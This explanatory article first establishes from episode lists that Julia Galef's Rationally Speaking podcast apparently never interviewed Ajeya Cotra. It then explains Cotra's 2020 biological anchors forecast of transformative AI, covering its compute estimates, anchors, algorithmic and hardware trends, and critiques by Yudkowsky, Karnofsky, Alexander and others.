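# Julia Galef, Ajeya Cotra and the biological anchors forecast of transformative AI

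## Did Julia Galef interview Ajeya Cotra on Rationally Speaking?

The published episode lists of Rationally Speaking, the podcast that Julia Galef hosted until December 2021, include no interview with Ajeya Cotra. Galef is an American writer on human judgment, and Cotra is a researcher who released a draft report in September 2020 estimating when artificial intelligence might transform the world. Galef released 19 episodes after the draft appeared, and none lists Cotra as its guest or the timing of AI as its subject. Searches have found no recorded conversation between the two on any other programme. Galef did interview forecasters about their craft in a handful of episodes, and other people interviewed Cotra about the draft a handful of times.

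Galef started Rationally Speaking in 2010 with the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci and hosted it alone from April 2015. In 2012 she co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. Her book *The Scout Mindset* (2021) contrasts scouts, who try to see things accurately, with soldiers, who defend what they already believe. She was working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy on an investigation of expert disagreement when Robert Wiblin interviewed her for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours (*Julia Galef on making humanity more rational, what EA does wrong*, 2017).

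Cotra wrote in *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread from early 2021, that she joined Open Philanthropy in the summer of 2016, after a computer science degree at Berkeley. She has worked on AI research and strategy since 2018, and in 2024, according to Wiblin, she led the organisation's grantmaking in technical AI safety. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Cotra is now on the technical staff of METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

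Cotra's draft concerned transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition depends only on AI's effects, so many narrow systems could meet it by remaking the economy together, even if none of them thought like a person. A program that passed for human in conversation but changed little else would not qualify. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, usually given as the probability that it will do so by various years, with a larger probability by 2040 than by 2030. A timeline for transformative AI and one for AI that outperforms people at every kind of work may give quite different years even if the forecasters agree.

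### The episodes after September 2020

Rationally Speaking was on a break when the draft came out. Episode 244 had appeared at the end of November 2019, and the page for number 245, *Are Boomers to blame for Millennials’ struggles?*, presents it as the show's return from hiatus. Between 9 November 2020 and 23 December 2021 Galef released these episodes:

| Episode | Released | Guests | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
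| 245 | November 2020 | Jill Filipovic, Joseph C. Sternberg, Patrick Fisher | Baby Boomers and Millennials |
| 246 | November 2020 | Angus Deaton | Deaths of despair; effective altruism |
| 247 | December 2020 | Michael Sandel | The moral limits of markets; meritocracy |
| 248 | December 2020 | David Shor | Mistakes in Democratic campaigns |
| 249 | January 2021 | Coleman Hughes | Racial colour-blindness |
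| 250 | January 2021 | Julian Sanchez | Technology companies that ban users |
| 251 | February 2021 | Matt Yglesias | The case for one billion Americans |
| 252 | February 2021 | Jonathan Haidt | Moral disagreement |
| 253 | March 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | Intellectual honesty; cryptocurrency |
| 254 | March 2021 | William Baude | Unfair laws; originalism |
| 255 | April 2021 | Louis Hyman, Veena Dubal, Harry Campbell | Pay of Uber and Lyft drivers |
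| 256 | June 2021 | Tim Harford | Judging statistics in the news |
| 257 | August 2021 | Raymond Niles, Amihai Glazer | Price gouging in emergencies |
| 258 | September 2021 | Kelsey Piper | Reasoning about COVID |
| 259 | October 2021 | Kathryn Paige Harden | Genes and educational success |
| 260 | November 2021 | Ezra Klein | Political polarisation |
| 261 | November 2021 | Kevin Esvelt | Dangerous biological research |
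| 262 | December 2021 | Toby Ord | Existential risk |
| 263 | December 2021 | Michael Faye | Cash transfers to the poor |

The show's own website confirms this. Its archive lists the same guests as the podcast feeds, running back from *Is cash the best way to help the poor?*, the final episode, and from *Intellectual honesty, cryptocurrency, & more*, number 253. The site has no archive month later than December 2021.

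Sixteen of the 19 episode titles in the feeds include the guest's name. The other three do not, so their guests have to be checked separately. For the episode on Boomers, Galef sought three perspectives, from Filipovic and Sternberg, who had both written books on generational conflict, and from Fisher. The show's page lists the first two, and the podcast index Tapesearch lists Fisher. The guests on *Are Uber and Lyft drivers being exploited?* were Hyman, Dubal and Campbell. In *“Price gouging” in emergencies* (2021), Galef interviewed two economists, Niles and Glazer, who think the practice does good, and raised counterarguments.

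The website dates episodes 249, 250, 252 and 255 to between January and April 2020, before Cotra's draft existed. These dates are evidently a year too early, since the feeds date all four episodes to 2021 and the website itself dates episode 248 to December 2020.

The published descriptions of these episodes mention artificial intelligence once, as one of several dangers that Toby Ord discussed in number 262. The descriptions are only a few sentences long, so a guest may have mentioned Cotra's work in passing. The episode list also can't rule out an unreleased recording or a private conversation, and both women did work for Open Philanthropy in 2017. But a full, published interview with Cotra about AI timelines would have had its own number, and other episodes have all the numbers from 245 to 263. An episode from before the break would have been too early to discuss the draft.

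### What Galef asked forecasters

Galef did devote a fair amount of airtime to forecasting. In an October 2015 episode of Rationally Speaking, she interviewed Philip Tetlock, a professor who has studied the accuracy of predictions for some four decades. Tetlock had recruited teams of volunteers for US government-sponsored forecasting tournaments, and they won by wide margins. The best of these volunteers are the "superforecasters" of his book *Superforecasting*. According to the episode's description, he and Galef discussed what the teams had done right, meta-uncertainty, and how far forecasting skill in one domain, such as politics or economics, should carry over to others.

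Meta-uncertainty is, roughly, uncertainty about one's own probabilities. A forecaster may put a 30% chance on an event and also be quite unsure whether the reasoning behind the 30% is any good. This is a small worry for a question with a long record of similar cases, because the record shows how often such estimates come out right. It may be most of the problem for a question about a technology nobody has built yet. Whether forecasting skill carries over to long-range questions matters just as directly for AI timelines. A tournament can show that a person is good at questions that close while it is running, but it doesn't test whether that person deserves the same trust about the middle of the century.

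Galef returned to measuring accuracy in August 2018, when she spoke with the physicist Anthony Aguirre in *Predicting the future of science and tech, with Metaculus*. Aguirre created Metaculus, a website that gathers users' predictions about science and technology. The description gives the example "Will SpaceX land on Mars by 2030?" They discussed why such predictions are useful, how to measure the site's accuracy, how to reward good forecasters, and why Aguirre chose not to run it as a traditional prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the probability.

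A probability is hard to mark right or wrong. If a forecaster says 80% and the event does not happen, the forecast was not exactly mistaken, because it allowed a 20% chance of that. One standard solution is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time.

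Squaring the error also gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but announces *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is smallest exactly when *p* equals *q*, so overstating or understating confidence worsens the score on average. The score works well for a site with thousands of closed questions but badly for a timeline, because transformative AI will arrive at most once, and one outcome is little evidence of whether the forecaster's probabilities were sound.

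Two weeks after the Aguirre episode, Galef interviewed Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute about the long-term future of humanity (Rationally Speaking, 2018). They discussed the common objection that nobody can predict or steer that future.

Galef interviewed Tetlock a second time as guest host of *The Ezra Klein Show*, in an episode that a bibliography on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, dates to 3 December 2021. The episode covered Tetlock's findings that the average expert predicts about as well as "a dart-throwing chimpanzee" and that more famous people tend to make less accurate predictions. It also covered how superforecasters approach real questions, such as whether robots will replace white-collar workers. Of the topics listed for her interviews with forecasters, that question is probably the closest to an AI timeline, though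 the episode description gives no date for it.

The episode with Ord followed a week later. Ord is an Oxford philosopher and the author of *The Precipice*, a book about catastrophes that could cut humanity's future short. Rationally Speaking (2021) says the conversation covered what led Ord to take such risks more seriously, which of them he considers underrated or overrated, and how to estimate the probability of existential risk. That probability is harder to estimate than anything in a forecasting tournament because no catastrophe of this kind has ever happened. With no past frequency to start from, forecasters have to rely on arguments about causes. Transformative AI presents nearly the same difficulty. The only precedent is a loose one, the Industrial Revolution, which helps forecasters describe what the event would be like but doesn't help much in predicting when it would happen.

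### Where Cotra explained the forecast

Cotra tried to get round the lack of precedents with a model that starts from the amount of computation in biological systems and ends with a probability of transformative AI for each year. She explained it to several interviewers, first to Wiblin for 80,000 Hours in January 2021. She told him why she had written the draft, but they spent much of the conversation on other subjects, including longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions. About a week later, Cotra opened a question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum and listed AI timelines first among the subjects she most wanted to discuss. Wiblin interviewed her again in 2023 and on 20 October 2025. The 2025 episode is mainly about AI companies' plans to turn AI labour towards safety work at the critical moment.

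Daniel Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, made the draft itself the main subject of his interview with Cotra. He published the interview on 28 May 2021 for AXRP, his podcast about research on existential risk from AI. The recording went wrong, so Filan released only a transcript, with square brackets around whatever he and Cotra added when they wrote it up. They discussed the model's structure, which parts are most important to get right, and how its estimates should affect what people do.

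Gus Docker interviewed Cotra for the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, from October 2022. It is the easiest introduction for a newcomer. It starts with what transformative AI is, then covers historical growth rates and some simpler forecasting methods. The discussion of biological anchors begins nine minutes in and lasts seven and a half minutes. The discussion of which year to expect transformative AI lasts eight minutes.

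## How does the biological anchors method arrive at a date?

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) forecast when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive by estimating when a developer could afford the computing needed to train it. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Cotra estimated how much training compute a transformative model would need if it were built with the algorithms of 2020. She then projected how fast better algorithms would reduce that requirement, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much a developer would spend on a single training run. The forecast for any year is the probability that the largest training run a developer could afford by then would be enough to produce a transformative model.

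Cotra defined a transformative model as a single trained model that, if copied and used everywhere, would make the economy grow about ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Nobody has trained such a model, so the computation needed to train one is by far the hardest part to estimate. Cotra looked to the human brain, which shows that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation it took to produce one. That question has several reasonable answers, and each is a biological anchor. The answers differ so much that her combined estimate, as she told Filan, spans about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

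### What a brain computes

Every anchor depends, directly or indirectly, on how much computing a brain does per second. Cotra took this figure from a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each fires about once a second. If each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP, the brain runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Neurons may also do complicated things internally, but there are about a thousand synapses for every neuron, so each neuron would have to do more than a thousand times the work of a synapse to account for most of the total. Cotra was satisfied with this argument, though she told Filan that many people find it too simple for an organ as impressive as the brain.

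Cotra put the transformative model at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the figure for the brain. She raised the estimate above the brain's because things people design tend to be worse than their natural counterparts. Cameras have fewer megapixels than eyes, for example, and solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to make. A reader's comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* adds dialysis machines and kidneys to her comparisons and gives her penalty for human design as about 2.5 orders of magnitude, plus or minus one. Cotra then lowered the estimate by an order of magnitude because a model could transform the economy without doing everything a brain does. The tenfold figure is her guess at the net effect of these adjustments, and she gave it wide error bars.

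### From a lifetime of learning to a neural network

The lifetime anchor, the simplest, is based on the computation a person's brain performs by the time they are a competent adult. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. If researchers could write down the learning algorithm that a baby starts with, training might take about that much computation. Cotra didn't find this plausible, since the models she knew of had always needed more experience than people to learn the same task. Epoch AI, a research group, adds in a 2022 guide to the draft that an estimate this low would imply that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, already had a substantial chance of being transformative. After Cotra's upward adjustments, the anchor's median is about 10²⁸ FLOP. She gave it a weight of 5%, meaning a 5% probability that it is the right anchor.

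The three neural network anchors together have 65% of the weight. For these, Cotra used the brain only to set the size of the model, and estimated the compute needed to train it from experience with existing neural networks. That compute depends on the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Cotra noted that typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She estimated that a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, since people speak two or three words a second and the fastest human reactions take about a tenth of a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, and she chose a value of about 30. A model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would then have around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

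Larger models also need more data. Drawing mainly on measurements of language models that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, Cotra estimated that a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times as many data points. With her central values, the formula for training compute is:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × 1,700 × *P*⁰·⁸

*P* is the number of parameters, and 1,700 × *P*⁰·⁸ is the number of data points. *F* is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much as a person would in one second, which for a language model is three or four words of reading. *H*, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds each data point lasts.

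Cotra tried the formula on a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed that each data point would take an hour of play, or 3,600 seconds, and that the model would be between a bee and a mouse in brain size, with 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a price she considered optimistic for 2020, that would cost $200 million, and she wasn't surprised that nobody had spent that much on it.

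### Why effective horizon length matters so much

Effective horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to a model made it better or worse. When a language model predicts the next word, the result is immediate. A StarCraft program may play for ten minutes before it wins or loses, a student may work on a problem for an hour before checking the answer, and an animal lives for months or years before it does or doesn't reproduce. Each of these gives one data point, and the model has to run until the result comes in. A model of a given size therefore needs 3,600 times as much computation per data point with a one-hour horizon as with a one-second horizon.

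Noisy feedback also increases the computation needed for training, but Cotra treated it separately from horizon length. An image classifier that is told only half the time whether it was right needs more images, and it can still process them in parallel. Making a pot of coffee takes a sequence of steps, and parallel processing can't reveal after the first step whether the coffee came out well. Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, but not that their horizons would be similar, because horizons were already getting longer, from about seven seconds for programs playing Atari games in 2015 to minutes for StarCraft and Dota in 2020.

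Cotra's case for a very long horizon starts from the premise that a transformative model would need to learn new jobs, or new fields of science, about as efficiently as people do. Standard training is far less efficient. AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, while human professionals practise for a few years. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on what would be about 3,000 years of reading. Cotra doubted that researchers would design a learning method as efficient as a person's by hand, so training would probably have to find one, which is called meta-learning. Evolution produced the human learning method by selecting among animals whose generations lasted months or years. Taken at face value, that suggests a horizon of months or years for the model too.

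She also had several reasons to think researchers could succeed with much less. A model can imitate experts, or people can reward behaviour that they know will help later, as adults do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. Developers might train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain the steps into long decisions. What a model learns on short problems may also apply to longer ones, as the rules of arithmetic do.

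The long-range part of a task may also be easy to learn. Suppose a simulated creature has to learn to control its limbs, with feedback at every step, and to walk left, which is rewarded only after 10,000 steps. If controlling the limbs uses 999 times as much of its capacity as choosing a direction, the average horizon is (999 × 1 + 1 × 10,000) / 1,000, or about 11 steps. Cotra wasn't sure how far this toy case applies to real training. But OpenAI's Dota program did learn to play strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes. It succeeded largely because its excellent combat made up for mediocre strategy.

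Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, which is why the method has three neural network anchors. The short one covers horizons from one subjective second to about 17 minutes, the medium one from there to about 12 days, and the long one from there to about 32 years.

### The genome, evolution and the weights

The human genome contains about 750 million bytes, far fewer than the brain has synapses, yet it is enough to specify a brain that can learn. Under the genome anchor, a transformative model does as much computing per second as in the neural network anchors but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. It therefore needs fewer data points, but each one lasts years because the training would resemble evolution, though it could search far more efficiently. The median estimate is about 10³³ FLOP. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10%. She told Filan that "we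 don't make models like that", and that attempts at something similar, such as using one search process to design another network, hadn't worked very well.

The evolution anchor requires the most computation. It assumes developers would have to repeat all the work of natural selection since the first animals with neurons, over a billion years ago. Epoch AI describes the calculation as assuming about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each computing on average about as much as a nematode worm. The median of 10⁴¹ FLOP implies a few thousand FLOP per second for each of them. Cotra gave this anchor 10% as well, and reserved the last 10% for the possibility that none of the anchors is high enough.

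| Anchor | Median training FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% or 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% or 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None is high enough | – | 10% |

The medians in the table come from Epoch AI. Its guide lists 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones, while other summaries swap the two figures.

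Summaries also differ on the number of anchors. The draft has six. Epoch AI sometimes treats the three neural network anchors as one, which makes four, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post from February 2026, refers to five. Only the labels differ, since all of them describe the same weighted average.

Cotra called the weights the most subjective part of the exercise. As a check, she gave all the anchors equal weight, and neither the median nor the probability of transformative AI within 30 years changed much. The probabilities for the next five or ten years did change, because she had deliberately lowered the probability of every scenario in which transformative AI would already be cheap. If it cost $1 million, she argued, somebody would almost certainly have built it, whereas at $30 billion she could believe that nobody had. She told Filan that if she had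 trusted such reasoning much less and expected sudden progress, her dates would have been at least five years earlier, and perhaps ten.

### Better algorithms, cheaper computing and bigger budgets

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Her two main sources were an OpenAI study, which found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on an image-recognition test had fallen 44-fold since 2012, and an older survey by Katja Grace of progress in six domains. Cotra capped the improvement for each anchor, allowing less for those that already required less compute. She considered the algorithmic progress projection the weakest of her three. With no algorithmic progress, the probability of transformative AI by 2036 drops from about 20% to 12%.

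Forecasters often combine algorithms and hardware in a single quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If algorithms become four times as efficient, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP achieves what would have taken 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP before.

Cotra assumed that the cost of a FLOP would halve every two and a half years at first and then level off. Hardware had improved by about 12 orders of magnitude in 75 years, and she guessed that it would improve by six more over the following 80.

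The forecast assumes that spending on the largest training run doubles every few months until it reaches about $1 billion in 2025. It then doubles every two years according to Epoch AI's guide, or every two and a half in Cotra's account to Filan, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. In both accounts it grows only with GDP after that. Cotra used megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project as a guide to the ceiling, which spending reaches around 2050 at the slower pace. Some critics told her that this was far too much money, and others that it was far too little. If the largest budget had been $100 billion at the outset instead of $1 billion, the chance of transformative AI within five years would have been 10% instead of 3%.

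### From one anchor to a year

This example uses a medium horizon of 30,000 subjective seconds, or about eight hours, and Cotra's central values for everything else. A model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)⁰·⁸ data points, which is about 6.5 × 10¹⁴. Multiplying that by 30,000 seconds and by 10¹⁶ FLOP per second gives a requirement of 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

On the other side, suppose that budgets (from 2025), FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency (both from 2020) all double every two and a half years. Effective compute then grows eightfold in each such period after 2025:

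| | 2025 | 2035 | Mid-2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest budget for one run | $1 billion | $16 billion | $512 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Training compute | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁹ | 10³² |
| Gain from algorithms since 2020 | 4 | 64 | 2,048 |
| Effective compute | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 7 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³⁵ |

Developers can afford this model in 2047. Even large errors in the compute requirement change that date little. The median for medium horizons in the table of anchors is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about a seventh of the figure here, and using it brings the date forward only to 2045. Shortening the horizon a thousandfold, to 30 seconds, brings it forward to 2039.

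This example leaves out the levelling-off, which has a larger effect on later dates. At the same constant rates, developers could afford even the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP in the early 2060s. In Cotra's actual model, that anchor does not reach a 50% probability until about 2090, according to *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Algorithms and hardware have reached their limits in the model by the 2070s, so after that only GDP growth increases the amount of computation developers can afford.

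### The result in 2020

Cotra calculated the requirement many times with random draws from her ranges, which produced a spread of possible requirements for each anchor. She combined the spreads by weight and compared them, year by year, with what developers could afford. For budgets and prices, she used only a single value for each year. The model gave a probability of about 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

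Cotra also ran the model with more cautious and more aggressive inputs. Her best guess for the probability of transformative AI by 2036 was 18%, with a conservative estimate of 2% and an aggressive one of 45%, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a post on the EA Forum. When she released the draft, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she called its specific numbers "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share its charts on social media.

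The forecast depends above all on the idea that scaled-up deep learning is enough. Cotra assumed that researchers could train a transformative model within a few years if some amount of compute within the biological range suddenly became available. She thought new ideas might reduce the compute needed but weren't necessary. She told Filan that somebody who gives that assumption a 10% chance can't get a probability above 10% from the forecasting model for any year this century. She allowed for the assumption being wrong by putting 10% on "none is high enough", which she let shrink to 3% by 2100 as researchers find new methods. If it had stayed at 10%, the probability for 2100 would have been about 70%.

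She also assumed that compute is the main constraint. Epoch AI supports this by noting that many algorithms became competitive only decades after researchers proposed them, once enough computing power was available. But a developer who can pay for the compute may still lack suitable data or training environments, in which case transformative AI would come later than the method predicts. Time could also be a constraint, because a data point that lasts several subjective years is practical only if the AI model runs much faster than a person. Cotra thought that processing many data points at once would keep most training runs to a reasonable length, though she was unsure about the evolution anchor and the longest horizons. Transformative AI might also come earlier than predicted, if many narrow systems together had a transformative effect before anyone could afford to train a single transformative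 model.

Finally, the trends have to continue for decades before they level off. Cotra set ceilings on them that mostly take effect after 2060, so her median depends much more on the rates of progress than on where progress stops. Raising the ceilings would increase the probability for 2100 but barely change the probabilities for years before 2050.

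## What reasons were there to doubt the forecast when it was made?

Cotra's median depends partly on the rate of algorithmic progress. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, she wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends", less than on the compute requirement, hardware prices or spending. She had also written most of the draft before July 2020 and hadn't worked in all the comments she had received since, and in *Draft report on AI timelines* she warned that the draft might well contain errors. Her critics raised further doubts, some about single inputs and others about the whole idea of starting from biology.

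### The input Cotra had studied least

Cotra took her rate mainly from the OpenAI study of image recognition, which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown published in 2020. They rebuilt six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it did as well as AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra did not examine Grace's older survey in detail, relying instead on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who read it as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months.

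Cotra then assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found for image classification, a narrow problem with a clear score that many researchers were working directly to improve. Nobody can work directly on the cost of training a transformative model that doesn't exist yet, so the savings would have to carry over from other tasks. They might also have to come from several fields at once, such as vision, language and motor control. Cotra saw "massive room for judgment" and expected some readers to adjust toward faster progress instead. They had some grounds to do so, because Hernandez and Brown had also found faster progress for some Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3.

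Over 30 years, halving every 16 months reduces the requirement about six-million-fold, while halving every two and a half years reduces it about 4,000-fold. In the earlier example of a model with an eight-hour horizon, the faster rate brings the date forward from 2047 to 2041.

Cotra told Filan that the most important input was the brain's FLOP per second, followed by effective horizon length. Nobody had studied horizon length directly. She suggested a test using a puzzle game that takes a good player an hour per level and gives no score until the end. If a model learned the game with much less compute than an hour-long horizon implies, she would put more weight on short horizons, which imply earlier dates for transformative AI.

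Cotra also raised the objection that the method took too little account of when it was used. Someone in 1960 with much the same estimate of the brain's computing power could have made much the same calculation and got a similar figure for the computation required, despite having far worse algorithms. She responded by making the range for model size so wide that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction hardly changed the result.

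### What the forecast was for

Open Philanthropy needed only a rough date. Cotra told Filan that the most important question for its grants was whether there was a plausible case that transformative AI had a probability in the tens of percent of arriving within 10 to 20 years. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the organisation, had already put that probability at 10% or more in 2016. If the case held up, Open Philanthropy would put more money into AI risk and could bet on particular institutions and techniques. If transformative AI were plausible only in 40 to 80 years, it would favour slower work, such as reaching high-school students, and would talk much less about AI.

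Cotra also compared her result with cruder methods. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, she described one called Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has never happened from how many times it has failed to happen. After *n* years without the event, the chance of it within the next *N* years is *N* / (*n* + *N* + 1). Counting from 1950, the rule gave transformative AI about a 30% chance by 2050, compared with roughly 50% in her model. She treated such methods as a baseline and would have worried if her own answer had been wildly different.

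### Do brains show how much compute AI needs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, rejected the method altogether in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue with real and invented opponents. The essay begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, would arrive around 2010. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. They reached it in 2008, but AGI did not follow. By then Moravec had moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

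Cotra's explanation is that Moravec counted the computation needed to run a mind but left out the computation needed to find one, which her anchors include. Yudkowsky thought her anchors repeated Moravec's mistake with a different quantity. In his view, when AGI arrives depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing AGI requires at each level of knowledge, and forecasters can graph only the first. He pointed out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would expect AGI to arrive once computers had a 20-watt power supply. We know enough about food and electricity to see that this comparison is silly, and he thought the comparison based on computation would look just as silly if we knew how brains and future AI used it.

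Yudkowsky's objection is to the structure of the forecast, and by itself it doesn't favour an earlier or a later date. If he is right, the anchors provide almost no information about when transformative AI will arrive.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that he would take an analysis of watts seriously if power were related to AI's abilities as computation is, so that AI improved steadily as it used more power and showed insect-like abilities at about the power consumption of an insect. His point was that the observed link between computation and performance supports the comparison with brains, and that no such link exists for power. This seems a good answer to the analogy, but it doesn't establish how far human engineering will differ from the brain in efficiency. For that, Cotra had only rough comparisons, like the one between cameras and eyes.

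### Would new methods arrive first?

Yudkowsky's other main argument does favour earlier dates. He argued that researchers look for the easiest route to a result and that their knowledge mostly accumulates, so by 2040 somebody would have found a different way to train AI, and nobody would be training a brain-sized network with a more efficient version of the 2020 procedure. He didn't think a steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent such changes. He thought Cotra's rate, applied to the past, implied that programmers with the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, which beat professional Go players a decade later, by using 8 to 16 times as much computing power.

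Scott Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Biological Anchors* collected several replies, including Christiano's comparison of chess programs. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. Modern hardware would have given the team well over a thousand times as much computation for the same money, so on that measure hardware contributed far more. But the old algorithms basically can't reach the 2015 standard of play, so software looks much more important if that is the target. A single rate of algorithmic progress therefore works for levels of performance that the old methods could already reach. Transformative AI was beyond anything the methods of 2020 had reached, so Cotra also had to assume that deep learning would keep improving with scale.

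Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to Open Philanthropy, defended that emphasis on compute. He argued that the computing power available to AI researchers had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, and that much of the progress in software came from having more compute to experiment with. If so, new methods tend to appear once there is enough compute to make them work, and compute is a reasonable guide to timing even when the methods change. Alexander considered this one of the two most persuasive points in the debate.

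Karnofsky's main reply was that Cotra had estimated when one brute-force route to transformative AI would become affordable, without assuming that developers would get there with the methods of 2020. They might find a cheaper route first, so he saw the estimate as a soft upper bound. He made the same case in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agreed with most of the weaknesses he had heard people raise. He also doubted that a new paradigm would dominate by 2040, because deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade, and paradigms had changed more often before 2012, when there was less progress.

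This defence partly conflicts with the headline date, because if 2050 is an upper bound, the median should be earlier, as Yudkowsky said. Cotra called the date a median anyway, for reasons that came from outside the model. She told Docker that forecasts of this kind tend to be oversimplified and had usually predicted AI too soon. She also wrote in the draft that the model probably overestimates the chances of transformative AI for years as near as 2025, when data or testing might hold developers back, and underestimates them for years like 2075, when somebody may already have found another route. Cotra judged that such errors roughly cancelled out. That judgment may have been sensible, but none of her calculations about brains or evolution supported it.

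Yudkowsky also had trouble saying whether the forecast was too early or too late. In his dialogue, a character speaking for Open Philanthropy points out that the forecast may be too early if current methods can't produce AGI at all. He saw "some justice" in this and separated two claims. He thought the biological estimate gave very little information about dates, and he believed for other reasons that Cotra's dates were too late. He expected the GPT design, if scaled up, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, so early AGI would depend on somebody finding a better method soon.

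### Was 30 years a suspicious answer?

Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's median was almost exactly 30 years away, and he suspected that adjustable inputs had helped her reach a respectable number. This objection is about her method and doesn't show whether her forecast was too early or too late.

The evidence for Platt's law is mixed. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past predictions and agreed that it didn't match the law well. When he left out every prediction later than 2100, a choice he called arbitrary, the fit improved and the median forecast was 25 years away. Karnofsky said his own median was 40 years away, and that several people who had used the same draft had medians of 15 years or less. Cotra also had less freedom in estimating algorithmic progress than the accusation suggests, because Hernandez and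 Brown's was the only real study of its kind at the time, according to a later Astral Codex Ten post. But she did choose how far to depart from that study.

Alexander changed the model's weights on the anchors, cut maximum spending to 0.1% of GDP, lowered economic growth, and assumed that computing prices would halve every three and a half years. He also restored a halving time of about 18 months for the computation that algorithms need. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This small shift doesn't show that the model is robust, because the changes partly offset each other. Faster algorithmic progress made the date earlier, while smaller budgets and slower hardware progress made it later. Alexander changed his own view very little, mainly because the draft's dates were close to what he already believed.

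### How much depends on cheaper computing?

The blogger Nostalgebraist, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, thought most of the model's detail was irrelevant. Computing had been getting cheaper exponentially for decades, a trend associated with Moore's law. If that continues for long enough, developers can eventually afford almost any amount of computation, even enough to rerun evolution. On this view, the model mostly restates an assumption about hardware. The objection is to that one input and how the model's structure magnifies it, and a reader who expects the trend to stall should expect transformative AI later.

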